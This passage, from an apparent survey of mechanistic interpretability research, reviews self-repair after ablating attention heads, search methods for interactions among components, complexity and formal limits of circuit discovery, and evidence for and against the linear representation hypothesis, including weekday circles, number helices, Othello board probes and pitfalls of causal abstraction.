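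If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair, the amount by which the rest of the model compensates, is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model compensated so much that the model's prediction improved. For some heads, the direct contribution to the logit had no clear relation to how much replacing the head lowered it.

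Part of this compensation requires no response from any later head or neuron, because it comes from the final normalisation. A head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter and the divisor smaller, which enlarges everything that is left. With S for the divisor before the replacement and S′ for the divisor after it, a head in the last layer has the following effect if no other component changes:

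change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as rough. Methods that hold the divisor fixed, such as relevance patching, omit this effect.

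The size of the effect also depends on how researchers remove a head. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens examined when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Some self-repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the network in a state that no real input produces. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the divisor during the test or not using zeros.

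Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of MLP neurons that stop erasing a head's output when the head is replaced. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly when a head is replaced, in ways that mostly cancel. A short list of neurons can therefore account for most of the net repair but omit much of the activity.

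Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that backups exist because each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then do the same job. The first to do it would also write a signal that the job was done, and without that signal a later head would do it instead. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a head whose contribution shrank when they fed its own output back into it, as the hypothesis predicts. But the heads that continue repeated sequences did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis probably describes only part of the network.

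### Corrections in undisturbed runs

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs, without first damaging the network as the earlier experiments did. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, most clearly in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart mostly wrote perpendicular or reinforcing vectors. A similarity of −0.2 is notable because two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never reach even −0.1.

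In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. It also involves one layer responding directly to the layer before it. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, much as in self-repair.

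Patrawala and colleagues used a matrix to approximate how the next layer responds around particular inputs, then examined the 50 directions in which the preceding layer's contribution was strongest. The next layer completely reversed the contribution along many of these directions and added about half as much again along others. The 50 directions held only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so the next layer was far from reversing the whole contribution. They suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove all but millions. They did not test this, but corrections were more frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context.

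The correction can't account for all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair. In models that have the correction, removing a layer also removes what the next layer would have corrected. The measured effect is therefore the part of the layer's contribution that remains after correction, which is useful to know but differs from the layer's original output.

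Repair may do only limited damage to the search for circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a circuit analysis only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. This argument is plausible for components with the largest effects, but less reassuring for those near the cut-off, or for narrow sets of prompts on which the repair may be complete.

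### Searching for a few interactions among many

Removing many parts at random reveals some effects that removing one part at a time misses. In the redundancy example, suppose each head is removed at random in half of the runs. The answer then depends on A in the half where B is absent, so removing A has an average effect of 0.5, whereas removing it from the intact model has no effect. A statistical model fitted to these runs can therefore identify both heads and, if it includes a term for the pair, show that one replaces the other.

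Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, used this idea to find interactions without testing every combination. They applied it to the words, sentences or image patches in a model's input, and removed them by putting a mask in their place. Any function of which parts are masked can be written as a sum with one term for each possible group of parts:

output = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of masked parts in T)

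The coefficient F(T) gives the strength of group T. If a and b in the redundancy example stand for two words, then

y = 3/4 + s_a/4 + s_b/4 − s_a s_b/4

where s is 1 for a word that is present and −1 for a masked one. With n parts there are 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to measure. SPEX assumes that only a few of them are large, and that those belong to small groups, usually of no more than five parts. The search then works as follows:

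1. Choose the masks in a pattern that merges the 2ⁿ coefficients into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one of them.
2. Shift the masks and run the model again. Each shift reverses the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which parts are in its group.
3. Read off the group from the sequence of signs. The shifts follow an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
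4. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which leaves some of the other sums with a single large coefficient, and repeat.

SPEX fits a function that predicts how a model's output changes when parts of its input are masked. For an input of 100 parts, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model, even though there are 75 million possible groups of exactly five parts. Kang and colleagues used it on inputs of up to about 1,000 parts, while earlier methods that enumerate interactions had handled only about 20. They measured faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output under new random masks that the fitted function predicts. SPEX's faithfulness was up to about 20% higher than that of methods that score each part separately. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it identified "never fails" as a pair that makes the review positive. On a question whose answer depended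 on three of 128 sentences, it ranked those three together as the most important three-way interaction.

Twenty thousand runs to explain one output is still a lot for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity. In two tasks, important groups usually contained smaller groups that were also important. If three words mattered together, for example, the pairs among them tended to matter too. More than 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one member from an important group were also among the most important. Decision trees are good at learning functions of this kind, so ProxySPEX fits a large set of small trees to the masked runs and then extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the time needed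 fell by less than the number of runs, about threefold on a small text classifier and fivefold on a model for images and captions.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a model. They took the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, switched off 5,000 random subsets of them, and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. This took around two and a half hours on one GPU. They used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and the reduced models did better on new questions than models whose heads were chosen with a linear fit. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer.

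This is direct evidence that interactions between heads matter in a model of moderate size, but the procedure may have created some of these interactions. After switching off heads in a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining ones to compensate, so each head's influence depended on how many others in its layer were still on. Accuracy also depends on whether the right answer crosses a threshold, which can create interactions between contributions that would otherwise simply add together. Because the experiment covered only three neighbouring layers at a time, it could not detect a head in layer 15 taking over for one in layer 2.

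SPEX and ProxySPEX both depend on structure that a network may not have. SPEX can fail when many coefficients are of similar size. ProxySPEX has trouble when a group of parts has a joint effect but its smaller subsets have none. For example, if the output is 1 only when exactly one of two parts is present, neither part has any average effect, so splitting on either one alone does not improve a decision tree's predictions. In a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly.

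Such failures usually show up as low faithfulness on new masks, so a researcher will notice them. A combination that random masking rarely leaves intact is more dangerous. Suppose a behaviour requires ten parts, all of which are present in normal use. Random masking leaves all ten in place only once in 1,024 runs on average. The behaviour then adds about 0.4% as much variance as a single part with an equally strong effect, and that variance is spread over 1,024 tiny coefficients. The fitted function could miss the behaviour entirely and still have excellent faithfulness.

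### What is hard in general and what can be proved

Any efficient search relies on some structure of this kind. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed what can be guaranteed without it. They found that many basic questions about circuits are intractable even in simple networks without attention. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can answer these questions for every network in a time that grows reasonably with the network's size. Accepting approximate answers does not remove the difficulty in general.

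These worst-case results rule out a fast method that always finds, for example, the smallest circuit. They do not show that trained networks are among the hard cases, and standard solvers routinely handle large instances of many problems that are intractable in the worst case. But the results do mean that a fast method that succeeds on some networks may fail on others, and that when it returns a small circuit, the researcher usually can't tell whether a smaller or different one exists.

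One option is to accept a weaker definition of a "minimal" circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four increasingly strict definitions. It illustrates them with a network of six parts whose outputs are combined by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, the parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0. The two x₁ terms cancel, as do the two x₁⊕x₂ terms, so the network outputs x₂.

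| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

In the second row, testing one part at a time is misleading. Parts 2 and 3 both compute x₁ and cancel each other. Removing either one leaves the other uncancelled and breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing both together has no effect.

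A quasi-minimal circuit takes very few tests to find. The complete network works and the empty one doesn't, so if the parts are removed one after another, in any order, some removal must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 parts. However, this guarantees only that one part of the resulting circuit is essential, and the others may not be. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to about a million tests.

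Hadad and colleagues found a condition under which a single pass that tries to remove each part once finds a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that stops working if any set of its parts is removed. The condition is that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. If a circuit still works without parts 2 and 3, it must then also work with part 2 put back, so removing part 3 alone would have been harmless too. The usual tests of a circuit do not meet this condition, but Hadad and colleagues show how to meet it with a stricter test. The circuit has to match the full network for every input in a continuous region, and for every value that the removed parts could take within a sufficiently broad range.

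Checking this requires a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The table shows results for the first requirement alone, on four small image classifiers. The robustness column gives the share of circuits found by ordinary testing that the verifier could confirm for all inputs close to the tested ones.

| Task | Robustness, ordinary testing | Time, ordinary testing | Time, proved circuit |
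|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most circuits found by ordinary testing came without a guarantee, even for tiny changes to the input. The proved circuits were all robust by construction and only slightly larger, but finding them took thousands of times more computation, on networks whose circuits contained between 6 and 30 parts on average. Current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

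Small interactions are a large part of why it is hard to prove how a large neural network will behave. A proof could in principle check every possible input, but a language model has far too many. Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024 to shorten such proofs by using an explanation of the network's mechanism to handle many inputs together. The proof then has to bound the effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 1,000 small terms, each of which can raise or lower a logit by 0.01. If their signs are independent and random, most of the terms will cancel, and the total will typically be about 0.3. But the proof has to cover the worst case, in which all 1,000 point the same way and add up to 10. If the right answer's logit leads by 4, the model will almost certainly be correct in practice, but the proof fails. Fixing it requires showing why the terms cancel or checking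 them case by case, which makes the proof longer. In a deep network, later layers can also amplify the uncertainty from earlier ones.

### The complex-systems objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the abundance of small effects counts against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that large models are complex systems, with "countless weak nonlinear connections" between their components, and that the behaviour of such systems cannot be reduced to the roles of their parts. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. A model's parameters can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the ones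 that matter for safety.

Evidence on how many interactions matter is mixed. Two hundred coefficients, out of an enormous number of possible ones, can reproduce how a model responds to masking a long review. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that countless weak interactions always dominate. But each review needs its own set of coefficients. Similarly, few of the neurons that stop erasing when a head is missing matter on any one token, and which ones matter varies from token to token. A model can therefore behave simply on each input and still have no short description that covers all inputs. No one has yet run a comparable search over all the components of a very large model, so it is unknown whether the sparsity persists there.

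Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour even without entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the parts is more informative than the parts themselves. Research on self-repair suggests a different reading. In the cases McGrath and colleagues examined, most other attention layers hardly changed. One later attention layer compensated for the removal, as did MLPs that erased less. Researchers found this by studying individual parts, though it does undermine the habit of judging a part by the effect of removing only that part.

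The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A search that reproduces nearly all of a model's variation would still miss the ten-part combination above, and a proof that covered it would have to account for every small term. Defenders of detailed analysis can reply that an explanation may be useful without being complete. For example, Rushing and Nanda argue that a few important components stand out, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that understanding should be judged by whether it supports prediction or some other practical goal. In online discussions of emergence, some people make a comparison with medicine, where researchers discovered many drugs by trial and error but needed detailed knowledge of cells to develop mRNA vaccines. These arguments justify studying mechanisms, but not relying on a partial explanation to rule out rare dangerous behaviour.

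Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach, representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons at once. This avoids searching through combinations of components, but the components still interact, because any change to a pattern has to pass through the later layers. Patrawala and colleagues note that researchers have had to amplify concepts to as much as ten times their highest natural strength to change a model's behaviour reliably, and suggest that the next layer's corrections may be one reason. In their own experiments, they had to more than double the preceding layer's contribution before the corrections began to weaken. The top-down approach also requires a way to identify the pattern that represents a concept, and researchers usually use a single direction.

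## Concepts that are not stored as single directions

Researchers usually look for one direction per concept because of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses (any property of the input, such as its language or mood) lies along a direction in the network's activation space, and the weak form is that only some features do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

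One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding one feature that is not a direction is no evidence about the others. A study that relies on a direction needs the more specific claim that its concept lies along a direction in the layer, model and kind of text it examines. Lee and colleagues argue that only claims that specify these details can be tested.

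### Probes and steering vectors

Two common tools depend on the hypothesis. A linear probe measures a concept. Researchers collect activations h from texts with and without the concept, then train a weight vector w and a constant b so that the following score is high for the first group and low for the second:

score = w · h + b

A steering vector changes the concept. The usual recipe averages the activations in each group, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the residual stream while the model writes:

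v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push.

The probe w and the steering vector v for a concept can differ even when both work perfectly, so a successful probe is weak evidence that its vector will steer. Suppose two neurons store "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), so that a text about a happy cat gives (2, 1). The vector (1, −1) is a perfect probe for "cat" because it scores 1 on a cat, 0 on happiness and 1 on a happy cat. But adding it to an activation adds two units of "cat" and removes one of "happy". Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe the general case in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If every activation h is rewritten in new coordinates as h′ = Ah, the steering vector becomes Av, but the probe must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its scores.

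### How many directions fit

A residual stream of several thousand numbers has only several thousand perpendicular directions, which seems far too few for all the concepts a language model represents. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, but the features then interfere with each other, so a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature.

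Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out how much room this takes. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of neurons. Leaving out constants:

| How the features are read | Neurons d |
|---|---|
| Any method, including non-linear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
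| Linear probes | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary |

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the other active features push a probe's score the same way. Each must then contribute less than 1/k of the tolerated error, and because the overlap between random directions shrinks only as 1/√d, d must grow as k².

This is good news for the hypothesis in one respect. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles log m, so linear storage can hold an enormous number of concepts. What it handles badly is many concepts at once, since doubling k roughly quadruples the neurons required. Adding a threshold to the probe, as a neuron in the next layer would, barely helps. (On ordinary text much of the interference probably cancels, so the practical cost may be lower than the bound.)

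Even when a network stores a feature along a single direction, too many other active features can prevent any linear probe from reading it accurately. A failed probe alone therefore does not prove that a concept has a curved representation.

### Seven days on a circle

The best-studied counterexample to the strong form is the days of the week. Put them at equal distances around a circle of radius 1:

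| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding two days is a rotation by θ = 103°, which works from any starting day, including across the weekend:

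(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

As with 10 and 2 on the clock face, days that mirror each other across the horizontal axis get the same value when projected onto it: Tuesday and Sunday, Wednesday and Saturday, Thursday and Friday. Tilting the axis can give every day a different value, but even at the best angle the closest two days are only 0.19 apart along the axis, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle.

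Steering with a single vector also fails, because the vector needed to move two days forward depends on the starting day. Moving from Monday to Wednesday takes (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Thursday to Saturday takes (0.68, −1.41). The usual method for finding a "two days later" vector averages these differences over all seven starting days, which gives exactly zero.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. They then ran a causal test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day prompts correctly and Llama 29, and both did much better on months (125 and 143 out of 144). For the test, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to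 a position on the circle. They moved that position to another day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

A plane is therefore enough to transfer the day of the week. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are still linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, but not every concept has just one dimension. They searched 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and found only a few multi-dimensional ones they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

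*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic with its ordinary machinery for addition rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into a sum produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, a strange side effect. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum.

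Much of this addition happens in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The two studies don't contradict each other about the circle at the day's token, which identifies the day. But the model computes the sum at the last token of the prompt, where the circle of months or days appears several layers after the answer, so finding the circle was not enough to infer the algorithm.

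The circle for days of the week may be smooth, but this is uncertain. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle recorded time continuously. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered models along a fitted curve instead of a straight line, and distances along the curve matched changes in the output.

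Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between days of the week on the activation circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the output changed gradually from one day to the next only when they steered close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then jumped in between. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with the 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the circle, in a direction linked to early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along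 the arc to the other candidate day.

The circle therefore looks more like seven separate states arranged in a ring than a continuous loop. Days of the week are discrete, so this may not hold for quantities that vary continuously.

### Helices, counters and shells

Representations of numbers have a related shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the activation for a number *a* with nine quantities, which are *a* itself and a sine and cosine for each of four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100). Together they trace a helix, a curve that circles while it advances. The circle with period 10 separates last digits, the one with period 2 separates odd from even, and the linear term *a* represents overall size.

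Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle, which requires multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A linear map of the separate positions of a and b on the helix cannot produce the position of a + b, but an MLP can. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that a few middle layers construct the helix for a + b and later layers convert it into an answer. At some layers, their nine-parameter helix fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. Patching the fitted helix into the model also changed its answers, so the helix does more than describe the activations. Feucht and colleagues found that circles with the same base-10 periods are also used to answer questions about months and hours.

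In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also found a curve in a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. It must count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the line's width, and judge whether the next word will fit. The count lies on a curve in a low-dimensional subspace, which attention heads twist to estimate how much room is left. Later in the computation, this estimate and the length of the next word lie along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Interventions on the activations supported this account.

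This is one of the more encouraging results for interpretability because the researchers explained an ability that nobody had directly trained, in a model that people were using, and included the non-linear steps. However, the work relied on a narrow task with a known right answer, and the exact shape depends on the range of counts examined. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix accounted for 69% of the variation in one model's character counts between 20 and 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300.

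The most thoroughly non-linear case is a representation made of nested shells. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running state, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored each token's position as a size instead of a direction, with the tokens nested like the layers of an onion.

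A version with two letters shows why this defeats a probe. Let the first letter add 1 to its own axis and the second letter add 0.1:

| Sequence | A axis | B axis |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A, A | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The four points lie on a straight line, and their second letters are B, A, B, A in order, so no single cut separates the As from the Bs. Reading the second letter requires identifying the first, subtracting it, and looking at what is left. In the smallest networks, interventions that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position failed, while interventions based on the shells worked.

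Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only the shell solution, while those with 128 or more learned a linear subspace for each position. The experiment covers one toy task and nothing close to a language model, so it does not show that larger networks always have enough room to avoid such codes. The causal evidence for circles and helices comes from models of about 6 to 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues list one larger example, a spiral arrangement of the chemical elements in Llama 3 70B. The line-length counter is from a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published.

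### When steering vectors are unreliable

Most steering targets are less clearly defined than weekdays, and nobody knows in advance what shape their representations take. Earlier work had shown that steering helps on average but does little on some questions and pushes the model the wrong way on others. Braun (2025) looked for warning signs of these failures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis made public in 2026. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

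Two measurements of the training data predicted how well steering worked. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the other, then checked whether these differences pointed the same way. The more they agreed, the more reliable the steering vector was. Steering also worked better where the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. The "two days later" example is an extreme case of disagreement because its seven differences point evenly in all directions.

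Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation in one fairly small model, and badly matched training examples would also make the differences inconsistent. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. For the same behaviour, they produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it is hard to say that the behaviour has a single direction.

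Steering does not strictly require agreement either. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) steers whether a model calls an external tool, in models up to Llama-3.1-70B. In the 70-billion-parameter model, activations from steps that used a tool fell on both sides of zero when projected onto the steering vector, which a simple direction for tool use would not produce. Steering still worked, and the proposed explanation is that each step begins with a heading in which the choice to call a tool is concentrated in one token, so steering at that token is enough. As with w and v, the direction that best separated the two kinds of step was not necessarily the one that best controlled them.

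Steering vectors that work are useful for controlling a model, and researchers have found them for some broad tendencies, including the misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. But a vector's success does not establish that the model stores the behaviour along that direction.

### The Othello board

Some concepts appear non-linear only because researchers have described them in the wrong terms. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Nobody showed the model a board or told it the rules, but it learned to make legal moves. The researchers could recover the position of the discs from its activations, clearly better with non-linear probes than with linear probes for black and white, which reached only 62% to 75% accuracy.

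In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to about 99%. Adding and subtracting the directions found by the probes changed the model's moves as though the disc had changed sides.

The arithmetic explains the gap. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then:

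colour = owner × turn

In Othello, a disc that is "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, so its colour depends on the product of owner and turn. No weighted sum of the two equals that product, even if the network stores both as perfect directions. The linear probes for colour could presumably still recognise empty squares, which would have kept their accuracy from falling further. The network does store the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours". In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), accuracy for this distinction rises from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later recovered the board from seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

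The board representation is emergent in the sense that nobody trained the network to form it, and a very simple tool captured it. But a person had to find the better description by thinking about the game. Changing the description does not help in every case. In the two-letter shell, asking whether the letters are the same or different is no better, because the letters match at the two outer points but not at the two inner ones.

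The non-linear probes in the first study accurately identified pieces as black or white, but they computed the colour themselves by multiplying a piece's owner (the current player or the opponent) by whose turn it was. A sufficiently flexible probe can therefore be accurate about a concept that the network never computes.

### Why flexible maps do not settle the matter

One way to guard against this is to require a causal effect. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, by changing the network and the algorithm in matching ways and comparing the results. For the names task, a candidate algorithm might have one intermediate variable: whether the person giving the drink was named first or second. The test then runs as follows:

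1. Train a reversible map φ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, with some of them reserved for the variable.
2. Run the network on two sentences and replace the reserved coordinates of the first with those of the second.
3. Use the reverse of φ to turn the result back into an activation, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if someone changed its variable in the same way.

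The share of correct outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If φ can only rotate the space, the method assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a simple version of the same idea when they copied one trained direction between film reviews. Some representations are curved, so it seems sensible to let φ be non-linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test empty. If φ can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

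- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The first three are close to true of ordinary language models, and the fourth is easy to meet in a large one. In the proof, φ acts roughly like a lookup table that gives the algorithm's answers regardless of the network's own mechanism. Since each activation identifies its input, φ can in effect look up which two inputs are involved in a swap. Since every output is reachable, φ can then map the swapped coordinates back to an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

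Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to train, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one on the names task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible φ gave near-perfect accuracy even for networks with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, so even the fifth assumption was unnecessary in their case. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout, including before training began. A linear map did well only as the model improved.

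Another experiment used a small network trained to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps found the intermediate results in the early layers but not in the third. Non-linear maps found them equally well in every layer, so the apparent evidence of where the network computed them disappeared. The non-linear maps still reached more than 80% accuracy on a random network.

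A linear map can miss a concept with a curved representation, but if the map is unrestricted, it can find a concept that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

A common reply is that the flexible maps are overfitting. Sutter and colleagues largely agree, and report that their map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old one in the philosophy of mind. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost anything can count as running almost any program. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which mappings to allow. This seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as a new case. The maps for untrained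 networks worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those sentences would have accepted the maps.

Another reply is to keep φ linear, at least where there is independent reason to think that the concept is linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the gender of a sentence's subject (−2 for "man", 2 for "woman") and another for the number of the verb (−1 for "is", 1 for "are"), and the model never uses gender to choose the verb. "The man next to the counter" has activation (−2, −1), and the same phrase about a woman has (2, −1). If we replace the first activation's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the second's, the result is (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the intervention links two directions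 that the model keeps separate. The researchers found linear maps that did this in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

High accuracy under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient, whatever the shape of the map. Transfer to a different task is stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on sums such as "6+8=", then used them to steer a model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the predicted values, which would not be expected if the map had only memorised its training prompts. However, the steering needed ten times the natural strength, so other parts of the activation probably matter as well, and the result is for a single model with 8 billion parameters.

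## Sparse autoencoders and the activity they leave unexplained

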